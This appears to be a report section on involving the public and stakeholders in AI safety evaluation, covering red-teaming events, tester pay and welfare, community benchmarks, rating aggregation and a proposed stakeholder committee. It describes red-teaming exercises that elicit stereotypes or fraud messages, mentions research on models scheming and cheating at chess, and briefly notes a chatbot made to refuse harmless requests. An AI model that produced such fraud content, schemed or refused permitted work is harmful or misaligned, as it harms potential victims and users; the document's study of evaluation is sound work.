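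Users' complaints are a useful check on red-teaming tasks. About 30% of the conversations that users flagged concerned advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of the STAR sample and less than 1% of DEF CON's. The gap shows that even a carefully planned exercise can give little attention to problems that bother users. It doesn't prove that red-teamers missed serious harm, since many of these users may have flagged an answer because it was useless.

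**Did matching the annotators matter?** Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of the relevant conversations. For everyone else, the paper's text gives 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%. The figures for each rule are more consistent. For hate speech, they were 50% among members of the group and about 40% among others. For stereotypes, they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. As with the DICES raters, a higher rate may reflect better understanding of an insult, lower tolerance for it, or both.

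Weidinger and colleagues found no clear difference between attacks by members of the targeted group and attacks by outsiders, who each carried out half. The chatbot broke the assigned rule in 26% of the members' attacks and 29% of the outsiders'. The researchers had expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group best. Perhaps they do, but outsiders apparently knew enough to get a similar result.

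If this holds for fraud, the pensioners' association would contribute more by judging conversations than by writing attacks. Pensioners know what would have fooled them, but imitating a swindler well may take other skills. STAR provides no direct evidence on this, because it matched people by race and gender, and only about 1% of its participants were 65 or older. All participants lived in the United States and worked in English.

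The random assignments also revealed that the model was more likely to repeat social stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A developer that tested race and gender separately would have missed this, because the model was no more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about one race than another, or about one gender than another.

### Who is consulted, and who is missing

Testing by members of the public is still unusual. Much red-teaming relies on existing sets of harmful prompts, and interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues show that few people help make them. All 22 practitioners they interviewed had a computer science background. Some had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science. One said that judging instructions for making poison gas would require professionals,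 and that the field could naturally collaborate with the humanities and social sciences.

The practitioners relied on their own judgement instead. One team collected stigmas for a dataset by asking people and reading papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another practitioner focused on illegal activities because he considered false news about celebrities less serious. He may well be right, but people who reuse such a dataset often adopt its ranking of harms without discussing it. Ten of the 22 practitioners worked with existing datasets in this way.

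Older adults and children were largely absent, even as imagined users. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners often did not address "risk for whom" and assessed harm to a generic population. Nineteen of the 22 practitioners tested only single messages, not conversations. Eight had people check some of the results, and most of the 22 had no particular criteria for choosing such annotators.

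Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is more informative about academic research than about red-teaming inside a large developer. Its findings still matter to developers that use public datasets, because the interviewers first approached the makers and users of the most downloaded and cited work. Academic testers can also lose their access. One lab told the interviewers that OpenAI had banned the lab from its programming interface for violating the terms of use, because the lab's red-teaming had produced harmful content.

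Singh and colleagues studied exercises that invited the public, interviewing 26 people and observing three events, beginning with DEF CON. They followed efforts including the AI Democracy Projects, which involved local election officials, and Hack the Future Greenwood, which a community organisation helped to run. An industry practitioner who had co-organised a public competition told them that a broad range of people should keep redefining what safety means.

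Singh and colleagues conclude that public red-teaming events involve people only after the important choices have been made, so participants can attack a finished system but can't shape its development. For example, a pensioner at an event might show that a chatbot will write a convincing message that appears to come from a bank. If the developer had consulted her during development, she could have questioned whether the chatbot needed to write in a bank's name at all. Singh and colleagues also want red-teams to examine the organisation that built the model and the society that will use it, as military and security red-teams often do. One of their questions is whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

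They do see people learning how AI systems fail as a benefit, one that attack counts leave out. This may be the main reason some participants come. It's a good reason to hold an event, but a developer shouldn't count a well-attended workshop as evidence that its model is safe.

### Pay and welfare

The complaint about unpaid labour is understandable, because companies with very large budgets get hours of testing from participants who receive only points and an interesting experience. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) list contracted experts, employees, volunteers, crowdworkers and ordinary users among those who do this work, and add that non-disclosure agreements often hide its conditions. Their group included the heads of red-teaming at OpenAI and Microsoft, so at least some people inside the industry took the problem seriously.

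Prizes are only a partial answer to concerns about fair pay for testers. Forbes interviewed a 23-year-old security engineer who had earned $10,000 on Gray Swan's platform in almost a year. He had entered more than 1,000 challenges, so he averaged less than $10 for each, and he may well have earned more than most testers. Gray Swan also uses the testers' attacks to train its own products, and investors recently valued the company at $200 million. However, the engineer had started breaking models for fun, and people who treat red-teaming as a hobby have no obvious grievance as long as they know who profits from it.

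Developers can pay members of the public for their time if they want their judgement as well as their enthusiasm. STAR's participants earned at least the local living wage and had no incentive to rush. They worked 3,236 hours, split almost equally between attacking and annotating. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would total about $65,000, which is very little for a leading AI company. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. Pay also affects who can take part, because unpaid events favour people with free time and a strong interest in computers.

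Harm to testers is a more difficult problem. Unlike content moderators, red-teamers have to help create the abuse they read. Those who belong to an insulted group have to get the model to produce severe abuse about themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which repeated exposure to abusive material psychologically harmed moderators and crowdworkers.

The 20 participants in Kim and colleagues' study turned their experience of discrimination into strategies for exposing the model's bias. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but the work also increased their sense of agency, because they saw themselves as protecting others. Both effects are plausible, and a study of 20 people and one stereotype can't show which will prevail in another group.

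The researchers warned applicants about offensive content, screened them for symptoms of trauma, and excluded seven people, whom they told about counselling services. These precautions are hard to object to, but the screening may remove the people whom discrimination has hurt most, which would weaken the evaluation. Those people could still contribute less directly, for instance by describing their experiences in an interview that other testers then work from.

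STAR built in rest breaks and let people opt out. It also found that outsiders attacked the model as successfully as members of the targeted group, which suggests that organisers could protect those members by asking them to judge abuse without having to provoke it. They would still have to read abuse, but could do so in smaller amounts and without inventing any.

### Fixed tasks and unanswered findings

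When organisers fix the tasks in advance, it's easier to compare models, and testers are less likely to spend most of their time on the same easy attack. STAR's finding about women of colour depended on strict assignments. But with fixed tasks, participants may never report a harm that the organisers didn't think of. Weidinger and colleagues accept that rigid assignments may hinder specialists, and suggest treating the assignments as a starting point.

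Two practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues categorised their tests at different stages. One defined 22 categories of risk before testing began, while the other collected conversations first and then sorted them into six types. Defining categories first makes testing systematic but can miss unexpected problems. Sorting afterwards can catch those problems, but the results depend heavily on who does the sorting. A public exercise could use both methods by reserving part of each session, perhaps a third, for testers to explore anything that worries them. The organisers would have to report that part separately, because its success rate wouldn't be comparable with the rest.

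That would let participants add to the list of harms, but it wouldn't oblige anybody to act on what they found. Singh and colleagues argue that organisers should concentrate on accountable responses to the findings if they want the public to trust them and keep taking part. Developers have some reason to resist a strict duty to act on every finding, because testers can be wrong, some findings are trivial, and a fix for one problem can cause another. A company might also avoid public exercises if every successful attack obliged it to change the model.

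Requiring developers to respond to findings would be much less demanding than requiring them to fix every problem. Before the event, the developer could promise to state by a certain date which findings it accepts, which it rejects and why, and then let the testers repeat the successful attacks on the corrected model. None of the published designs described here includes such a promise. Public data is a weaker substitute, and some is already available. Weidinger and colleagues could compare STAR with DEF CON because outside researchers had access to the earlier conversations. But those conversations only show how the old model behaved, so the pensioners would need to test the current chatbot to find out whether it still writes the message from the bank.

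## How can participants set the criteria and interpret the results?

In public red-teaming, a pensioner can show that a chatbot will write a fake message from a bank, but she rarely gets to decide whether that counts as a failure or how many failures are too many.

Programme evaluators, who judge whether schools, clinics and aid projects do what they should, have argued since the 1970s about how to share decisions about criteria and interpretation with participants. Some AI researchers now use similar methods, though mostly with small groups and on subjects such as health advice or cultural images rather than weapons or hacking.

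### Practical and transformative evaluation

*Framing participatory evaluation* (Cousins and Whitmore, 1998) distinguishes two traditions. In practical participatory evaluation, which developed in the United States and Canada, evaluators work with people who can act on the findings, such as programme managers, on the theory that people make more use of results they helped to produce. Transformative participatory evaluation, which has its roots in Latin America, adult education and international development, aims to give more power to people who have little, partly by having them investigate their own situation.

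The two aims lead evaluators to invite different people. Global Family Research Project's *Participatory Evaluation Enhancing Evaluation Use and Organizational Learning Capacity* describes a practical version that admits only "primary users", who are responsible for the programme or have a vital interest in it. For the invented chatbot, the obvious primary users of a safety test are the managers who decide on its release, so the developer could follow the practical approach without involving any pensioners. Involving pensioners because the chatbot could hurt them is closer to the transformative kind.

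Cousins and Whitmore compared projects on three dimensions: control, selection and depth. Control ranges from the evaluator making all the technical decisions to the participants making them all. Selection ranges from including only primary users to including every group with a legitimate interest. Depth ranges from consultation, in which participants decide nothing, to involvement in every stage from the design to the use of the results. Their definition of control leaves out whether and when to hold an evaluation. This is a large omission for AI because a developer could give the pensioners' association full control of a fraud test but schedule it for the month after launch.

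A project can score high on one dimension and much lower on another. In *Unpacking the Participatory Process*, Weaver and Cousins split selection into three parts (how diverse the participants are, how equal in power they are, and how manageable the process is) and used the expanded set of dimensions to assess a review of volunteers at a palliative care unit in Ottawa. Weaver, the evaluator, ran the review with three managers, three volunteers and a nurse. The nurse persuaded the others to survey nurses as well as volunteers, and everyone helped edit the questionnaires and interpret the answers. Weaver gave the project 5 for depth and 2.5 for control, a middle score meaning that the members shared control.

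Even this sharing took time. At first, Weaver and the director of patient care dealt with technical questions quickly, and one volunteer said she felt like a "rubber stamp" for decisions the two had already made. The same could easily happen to a pensioner who asks an engineer why the team chose ten tries. Weaver also gave the project 4.5 for diversity, which seems generous because nobody had invited patients or their families.

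### How good is the older evidence?

Stakeholder involvement in programme evaluation has a long history, but the evidence on it is thin. Brandon and Fukunaga, in *Methods Used in Empirical Studies of Stakeholder Involvement in Program Evaluation*, searched 7,580 publications from 1985 to 2010 and found only 43 peer-reviewed articles that had collected data on the subject. Of these, 31 dealt with actual evaluations, and 23 of the 31 were single cases. Sixteen of the 43 had data on fewer than 25 participants. Researchers most often studied programme staff, administrators or board members, and evaluators, so they paid less attention to the people the programmes were meant to help.

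Brandon and Fukunaga could not assess the quality of these studies because the articles gave too little detail about methods. In the final version of their review, published in 2014, they found reports that stakeholders were willing to take part and satisfied with the experience. The findings on resources were mostly negative, because involvement takes staff time and money. Daigneault (2014) examined the common hypothesis that participation makes people more likely to use an evaluation, and noted that only a minority of the research on it was quantitative. The hypothesis is plausible, but a developer that expects participation to improve its decisions is relying mainly on case studies.

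The name of a method is also a poor guide to how much say participants get. In *Citizens and Evaluation*, Bundi and Pattyn (2022) reviewed 22 evaluation models and surveyed experts who had helped develop them. In "empowerment evaluation", citizens can carry out the whole evaluation with specialists' support. "Responsive evaluation" sounds similar, but one of the experts said it carried no expectation that citizens would make decisions at any stage.

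### Panels that write rules

A deliberative panel works somewhat like a jury. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) explains that organisers choose a small random sample of people to reflect the range of views in the population. Members discuss the trade-offs with experts and can change their minds when they hear new evidence. A panel for the invented chatbot could question a fraud investigator and an engineer, then decide whether a 5% failure rate over ten tries is tolerable.

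Panels for AI have mostly worked on rules for how a chatbot should behave. In the STELA project, for example, members of underrepresented communities in the United States helped define the rules through deliberative focus groups. An evaluator could also use such rules to decide what counts as a violation, but someone would still need to decide how many violations are acceptable.

Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment, involved many more people but had them vote instead of deliberate. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. It and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements supported across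 the main opinion groups, and reworded them for training.

About half of the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own. The researchers trained one model on each list, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test while performing about as well in language and maths. This was a research model, but Anthropic later added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The public therefore had a small effect on a commercial product, but Anthropic chose which principle to adopt, and the participants had no say over how the company tested the finished model.

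### Benchmarks written by communities

Communities have more influence over evaluation when they write the test questions and the scoring criteria. The Collective Intelligence Project tried this in India in the summer of 2025 with Karya, an organisation that offers paid data work to people with few opportunities, and Microsoft Research India. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting benchmark, Samiksha, which tests how chatbots answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

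The researchers interviewed five civil-society organisations working in healthcare, which suggested what people were likely to ask and what a good answer required. The researchers turned this advice into instructions for 15 paid data workers, who wrote questions from their own experience and concerns or adapted questions to their own language. The data workers then scored three language models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy, using criteria the researchers had developed in consultation with the organisations.

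This division of work was sensible because the organisations had little time and the data workers could do the detailed scoring. Outsiders influenced the framing and design, and their judgement produced the scores. The research team designed the process and analysed the results. The test now included questions that a translated medical exam would probably have left out, but the models' developers could still ignore the scores.

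Fifteen data workers can't represent the users of three languages. They were aged 19 to 36, 14 of them had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. They were well placed to notice an awkward phrase in Malayalam, but less able to judge how a grandmother with little schooling would understand the advice. Four of the five organisations already ran their own chatbots, so they knew what people ask but also had a stake in how chatbots are judged. Data workers can tell whether advice fits the way a family lives, but it may take a doctor to recognise a wrong dose.

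Hamna and colleagues also had language models score the answers. The models were very consistent but gave most answers similar scores. The human scores varied more and reflected subtle differences in language, completeness and factual accuracy. Some of this variation may be noise, but a team that replaced the people with a model to save money could lose the distinctions it recruited them to make.

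In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), community members similarly helped define how evaluators should score AI images of objects from their own cultures, including Kerala's. They contributed knowledge that is hard to get from reference photographs and said how they wanted their culture to appear. It helps to record this knowledge and these preferences separately, because an outsider can check whether a lamp has the right shape but can't overrule people on how they wish to be shown.

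*MonitrLLM* (2026) lets a community collect evidence from its members' everyday use of chatbots. Members install a browser extension and fill in a form, which the community can adapt, about what they were trying to do and whether they succeeded. The community can also host the system itself, which gives it more control over the data than a developer's feedback button would. Because members can only report on models they already use, this method is better suited to finding problems after release than to deciding whether to release a model.

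### From a concern to a measurement

Participants often start with a concern that nobody can measure directly. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, a framework presented at a conference in 2026, propose six stages for turning such concerns into measurements and taking the results back to the people who raised them. Their example is a school that is considering a chatbot for its classrooms:

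1. Teachers, school leaders and the community say what worries them. Evaluators summarise one worry as "over-reliance", meaning that teachers and students might defer to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement.
2. The evaluators decide what over-reliance would look like in a classroom and design tests that could reveal it.
3. A varied group of people tries the chatbot, including some who don't normally use AI.
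4. The evaluators analyse what happened, for example how often teachers check that a quiz written by the chatbot covers the required material.
5. Participants and other stakeholders discuss the local results and what they mean.
6. The school keeps monitoring the chatbot, and the findings can lead to new questions.

The main advantage of this procedure is that anyone can trace a number back to the concern behind it. If teachers think the rate of unchecked quizzes is a poor measure of over-reliance, they can point to the stage where the evaluators went wrong. But the school is hypothetical, so the example provides no evidence that real teachers would recognise their worry in the final number.

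Stakeholders have the least influence in the middle stages. Suppose the pensioners' association says that a swindler "is kind to you for weeks first". Evaluators might name this "gradual trust-building" and measure how often the chatbot, when asked to write as a new friend, brings up money only after several friendly exchanges and then advises secrecy. If long conversations prove too expensive, someone may cut them to three messages. The measure would then miss most of what the association meant, even though its name hadn't changed. Evaluators could catch this with little effort by showing the association a few scored conversations before the main test.

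A concern can also be left out of an evaluation because it is hard to measure. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a 2024 workshop at which Alex Givens, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, discussed New York City's law on audits of hiring tools. When advocates asked why the audits didn't cover discrimination against disabled people, they were told it would be too difficult to measure. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research argued at the same workshop that some information about a potentially serious risk is much better than none. By that reasoning, a rough measure of trust-building would be worth having, provided evaluators report how rough it is.

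Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that CIRCLE is also slower than an automated benchmark and requires more expertise, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. They suggest shared libraries of tested measures, so that a school or pensioners' association wouldn't have to start from scratch each time.

### When the ratings are divided

Participants may agree on the questions and still disagree about the answers, as the DICES raters did. Suppose a team asks everyone in two groups to judge whether the same chatbot responses are harmful. Group A supplies 80% of the raters and flags 10% of the responses, while Group B supplies the other 20% and flags 30%. The team can calculate an overall rate in at least three ways.

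| Rule | Calculation | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all ratings | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% | 14% |
| Give each group equal weight | (10% + 30%) ÷ 2 | 20% |
| Use the worst-affected group | the higher of 10% and 30% | 30% |

If the acceptable limit is 15%, the chatbot passes under the first rule and fails under the other two. If the limit is 25%, it fails only under the third. The arithmetic is correct under all three rules, so the choice between them depends on how much each participant's judgement should count.

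Pooling ratings gives every rater the same weight. This is reasonable if the raters resemble the users and the aim is to describe the average user's view. But it also means that a problem has less effect on the result when it affects a smaller group.

Equal weighting gives each group the same influence whatever its size, so each rater in group B counts four times as much as each rater in group A. This needs a reason, such as a history of ignoring group B. The team must also decide how to define the groups, which can change the result. If it splits group A into two halves that each flag 10%, the average across the three groups drops to 16.7%, although no rating has changed.

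Judging the chatbot by the worst-affected group's rate means that no benefit to group A can make up for harm to group B. This rule is attractive for serious harms. For milder ones, it gives the most easily offended group nearly a veto, and the developer may respond by making the chatbot refuse requests that most people find harmless.

The worst-group rule is also sensitive to chance, for much the same reason that taking the highest child's score raised household scores in Allegheny. If ten groups all had a true rate of 10% and each supplied 100 independent ratings, the highest observed rate would typically be around 15%. A team that uses this rule needs enough ratings from every group, which means recruiting extra people from the small ones.

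The three overall rates don't show whether the groups object to the same answers. Suppose group A flags 10 of 100 answers and group B flags 30, with the members of each group agreeing among themselves. If B's 30 include all of A's 10, there are 30 answers to examine, but if the two sets don't overlap, there are 40. Depending on the overlap, between 20 and 30 answers worried only group B, and these are the ones to discuss.

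Delgado and colleagues distinguish aggregation from deliberation. Aggregation uses a formula to combine people's existing preferences, often about options that experts wrote in advance. Deliberation before the final ratings could clear up misunderstandings, such as when only group B recognised a threat, but the team would still need one of the three rules to handle differences in tolerance. The team should also keep the original ratings, because people sometimes give way to a confident speaker without being persuaded.

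Participants can help choose the rule, provided they do so before anyone sees the ratings. Publishing the 10% and 30% figures alongside the overall rate lets readers apply a different rule. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) goes further and proposes that developers pair every aggregate score with at least one evaluation in which affected communities decide what counts as evidence and how to interpret the outcome. In speech recognition, for instance, people whose speech the system often misrecognizes could say which errors matter to them.

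### How often do participants get this much say?

Most projects that call themselves participatory have given people much less influence. In 2023, Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers about designing AI systems with stakeholders and interviewed 12 of the researchers. All 80 projects let stakeholders influence the user interface. Only eight involved them in deciding the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them comment on matters such as the type of model or its decision threshold.

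In 74 of the 80 projects, the project's leaders chose the participants, sometimes by asking whoever was easy to reach. Of the 68 projects that collected preferences through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, 57 contacted people only once. One researcher admitted that "participatory" meant two hours in their work, and argued that this was better than nothing. That is probably true for commenting on a screen layout, but two hours is very little time to learn what a failure rate means and then set a limit on it.

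Delgado and colleagues found that none of the projects let stakeholders reject the use of AI altogether. They point out that this follows from their choice of papers, which all described an AI project already under way. A community that had persuaded a hospital not to buy a chatbot would not have appeared in the sample.

Companies' reasons for involving people also differ from those that outside bodies recommend. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil-society groups, with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. Documents from 26 of the 29 organisations recommended involving people to rebalance decision-making power. Among the practitioners, 58% said they involved people to understand their needs, but only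 11% said they did so to give people affected by the system a say.

The choice of participants followed the same pattern. Of the practitioners, 58% involved typical users. Only 4% involved the general public, though 28% said that their system affected it. Similarly, 11% involved people who don't use the system, though 32% said that it affected such people. The pensioners in the fraud example belong to this group, because only the swindler uses the chatbot.

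The timing of participation also limits how much influence participants have. The most common methods were prototype testing and usability testing, which companies usually do after settling a product's purpose. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with its users or other people it would affect. One described pressure from management to "try and get the answers that we want". A manager with that attitude could also delay a participatory evaluation until its results no longer mattered, or keep asking new groups until one agreed.

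Most of the survey's respondents came from a paid online research panel, and ten interviews are too few to describe an industry. Neither study looked specifically at safety evaluations, where practice may be better or worse. But the little direct testimony about evaluation is similar to their findings. At the 2024 workshop, Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that even when frontline workers and community members take part, they rarely get to shape how AI is measured. He recommended asking them what success would look like before anyone builds the tool, while the answer is still easy to change.

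## How would a balanced stakeholder committee work?

Holstein advises asking people early what success would look like, which requires someone whose job is to ask. A balanced stakeholder committee, a standing group with a defined role in the four decisions, could do this. Unlike visitors to a red-teaming event, its members would serve from one model to the next, so they would have time to learn what a failure rate means and could notice if a developer began to calculate it differently.

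No such committee appears to have shared in all four decisions in any published AI safety evaluation. Other fields already use the components. Governments appoint balanced advisory bodies, scientists register their analyses before collecting data, and rival researchers occasionally design an experiment together. Combining these practices to test an AI model is still a proposal, so any account of how the invented chatbot's committee would behave is partly guesswork.

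### Mandate, members and votes

If the chatbot's developer agrees to a committee of nine people, the committee's mandate should name the decisions it shares with the developer. A developer could satisfy a mandate to "advise on safety" by giving the members one presentation a year. A more useful mandate would let the committee approve the question and the failure threshold for every fraud test, and publish its own interpretation of the results.

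The mandate also needs a rule for missed deadlines. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the developer gains by sending the papers late, but if it blocks the release, any member who dislikes the product gains by stalling. Once the committee has approved a first threshold, keeping the latest one in force until members agree on a replacement would avoid both problems.

A committee of nine could have three members from business (the developer, a bank and a company that builds products on the chatbot), three from affected groups (the pensioners' association, a charity for fraud victims and a union for bank staff), and three from technical fields (a statistician, a security engineer and a criminologist). If the developer picks all nine, it can choose a pensioner who is likely to agree with it. The pensioners' association could instead choose its own representative, which would also make her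 answerable to the people she represents.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a more elaborate procedure for a panel the United Nations was planning. After open nominations, the Secretary-General would draw up a list of experts and a council of 40 countries would approve it. The main expert committee would exclude anyone who currently worked for a government or a company, or earned significant consulting income from either. But each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three with industry ties. A committee for AI evaluations would need a similar exception, because many of the people who know how to test the newest models work for the companies that build them.

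Unlike the bank's representative, who would read a 60-page test plan during working hours, the pensioner would not be paid for the time. A flat fee for members, whatever they conclude, would reduce that disadvantage, though it also matters who provides the money. Morse and colleagues suggest renewable two-year terms. In AI, that is long enough to see several models, and staggering the terms would prevent the committee from losing all its experience at once. A fixed term protects a member who criticizes the developer only if the developer can't dismiss her early.

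Voting rules can matter as much as the number of seats. If the three groups each vote as a bloc, any two can outvote the third, whether a decision takes a simple majority (five votes) or two-thirds (six). If the other groups split, the business members need two more votes under a simple majority and three under the two-thirds rule. Requiring unanimity would give the developer a veto over any tougher test. Alternatively, the developer could attend without a vote. Under the European Commission's rules for an earlier AI expert group, observers could join discussions but could not vote or help formulate the advice.

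Members who lose a vote need a way to tell the public why they disagreed. Morse and colleagues would let any country on the council add a dissenting footnote to the panel's main report, but changing the text itself would need the support of two-thirds of the council. Separate advisory councils for industry and civil society could add footnotes only if their members were unanimous, so one member could block a footnote that all the others wanted. The chatbot's committee should instead let any member publish a short signed dissent.

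Some organisations also give someone the job of disagreeing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) mentions a unit that Israeli intelligence set up after the 1973 war to challenge prevailing assumptions. A similar role might help a committee whose members get on too well to challenge each other.

Finally, the developer and the committee have to agree on whether the committee's advice is binding. It could be binding on only some matters. For example, the committee's choice of question and threshold could be final, while the developer kept the decision to release the chatbot and the legal responsibility for it. A weaker arrangement would let the developer reject any advice as long as it published its reasons, which would still give the committee more influence than most participants in AI projects have had.

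### From the question to the minority view

The committee would approve the question an evaluation is meant to answer before anyone wrote test prompts. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming should begin when a company first thinks of a product, with questions such as whether it needs AI at all, how different groups might be affected, and what the system must never do. People don't need to be engineers to ask these questions. For example, the developer might propose to test whether the chatbot refuses requests for help with fraud. The committee could change this to whether a fraudster can, in an afternoon, get a usable script for winning an old person's trust, which is a harder test for the chatbot to pass.

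**Design.** Pre-registration means writing down the test and the analysis, and depositing a dated copy, before collecting any data. The plan for the chatbot test would list the 200 prompts, the ten tries, what counts as compliance, who grades the answers, and the 5% threshold. The developer could still report unexpected findings, but would have to label them as unplanned.

Definitions deserve the most attention. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises a study of whether models cheat at chess because its definition of a "hack" included making an unexpected move, which might just have been a bad one. A chess player with no knowledge of AI could have spotted this problem in the study plan.

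The committee could interpret the results before it saw the developer's explanation of them. People who have already heard that 3% is reassuring may not ask about the 20%. The evaluator would send the committee the tables and a sample of graded conversations, perhaps with the models' names hidden. Each member would write down a conclusion privately, so that nobody simply followed the statistician. The committee would then agree on a joint reading and deposit it before the developer presented its own account. Members could still change their minds, since the developer might know that a grading program had failed, but readers would see both versions. No AI developer is known to have tried this.

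**Reporting.** The committee could check the draft report against a published list. The Canadian government department ISED provides one in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to disclose:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to
- what they measured and how
- the model's version and settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
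- any potential conflicts of interest, such as a relationship with the developer

ISED illustrates why uncertainty matters with a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval, the plausible range for its score on similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scored 87 may be no better. ISED addresses these recommendations to evaluators and does not call for statements from stakeholders. A minority view would be an addition, in which the pensioners' representative might write that the test stopped after ten tries but a swindler would keep trying.

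### What "balanced" can mean

The chatbot's committee has three seats for each group. This kind of balance is easy to count, but it depends on how the organisers define the categories, as it did with groups of raters. If all three technical members earn their living from contracts with the developer, business interests may in practice control six of the nine seats.

A second meaning of balance is equal representation of viewpoints. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, note that a small, tight-knit group of authors writes most papers claiming that AI models scheme against people. These authors also tend to expect AI to match or exceed human intelligence fairly soon. A committee could include one of them from a company, one from a charity and one from a university, and still represent only one viewpoint. But viewpoints are difficult to balance, because somebody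 has to list them first and members' views are supposed to change during discussion.

The third meaning of balance is that no single interest controls the outcome. Groups may have different numbers of seats, as long as none can pass or block a decision alone. This is the most practical standard for AI evaluations, but checking it requires knowing members' employers and funding as well as their job titles.

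The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 combines the second and third meanings. It covers groups that federal agencies set up or use for advice. It requires their membership to be "fairly balanced" in terms of the points of view represented and the work the committee does, and requires safeguards against inappropriate influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. The Act sets no quotas, and American courts have disagreed about whether its wording is precise enough for a judge to enforce. The Act wouldn't apply to a committee that a developer set up for its own use.

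The EU's AI Act is more specific about categories. It provides for an advisory forum that advises the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 67* requires a balanced selection of members from industry, start-ups, smaller businesses, civil society and academia. Membership must also be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial ones, between smaller businesses and others. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the aim is to prevent any single category of interest from dominating.

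The European Commission announced the forum's members on 1 June 2026 and says it chose 174 from more than 700 applications. Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* reports that they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. At their second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. The Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* names them as Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, for the non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos of the Portuguese company Starkdata, for the commercial members.

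The forum's balance is already disputed. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about 21% of the total, and considers this too few. ECNL has an interest in the answer, as a non-profit legal organisation with a seat on the forum. Its count is also a rough measure of the legal requirement, because a public university may be non-commercial without registering as a non-profit, and a trade association may be a non-profit that represents companies. The law doesn't define balance as equal numbers, but the forum would be hard to call balanced if commercial interests did hold around four-fifths of the seats.

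ECNL also complains that the selection ended nine months after applications closed, so the forum missed consultations in the first half of 2026. Even a balanced committee is of little use if officials don't ask for its advice in time.

The forum is a poor model for the chatbot's committee in other respects. It gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board requests them, and Article 67 gives it no say in how a developer tests a model. The Commission must choose members with recognised expertise in AI, which would probably exclude most people whose expertise comes from having lost their savings to fraud. However, the Commission must consult the forum when requesting technical standards under the Act, and members could influence how companies test AI systems in future through those standards.

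### Weak claims and agreed tests

Critics can reasonably object that a balanced committee gives weak claims the same standing as strong ones. If eight members accept that the chatbot fails on 20% of the prompts and the ninth insists that chatbots can't help fraudsters at all, a report that gave both views equal space would mislead readers.

Part of balancing a committee is giving seats to parties because their interests are at stake, not because they hold a particular view of the facts. The bank is entitled to argue that a strict threshold would make the chatbot useless to its staff, because the bank would bear that loss, but it isn't entitled to choose its own figure for how often the chatbot fails. Morse and colleagues propose that their panel's main report include "all credible positions", which filters out some nonsense but leaves open who decides what is credible.

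Experts can be wrong as a group about which views are credible. Summerfield and colleagues recall that in the 1970s many linguists and primatologists believed that apes were on the verge of mastering human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe had signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace, at first an enthusiast, recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. A panel of leading experts in 1978 might well have dismissed the sceptical view as not credible. Terrace's systematic counting settled the matter, which giving sceptics half the seats would not have done.

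Adversarial collaboration is a deliberate attempt to set up that sort of test. Opponents agree in advance on an experiment, what each side predicts, and which results would count against them. A neutral party often runs the experiment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to exchanges of hostile articles. In a recent example, supporters of two theories of consciousness helped to design experiments that could distinguish between the theories. The results, published in 2025, contradicted some predictions of each theory. Neither camp gave up, but both now have specific failures to explain.

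Summerfield and colleagues mention adversarial collaboration in passing as a tool for research on scheming. A stakeholder committee could use it whenever its members disagree about a fact. Suppose the security engineer thinks that long conversations with the chatbot are no riskier than single messages, and the pensioners' representative thinks they are much riskier. They could agree to test 100 fraud scenarios both ways, and to add long conversations to the standard test if the chatbot fails at least ten percentage points more often in them. Otherwise, the committee would leave them out and save money.

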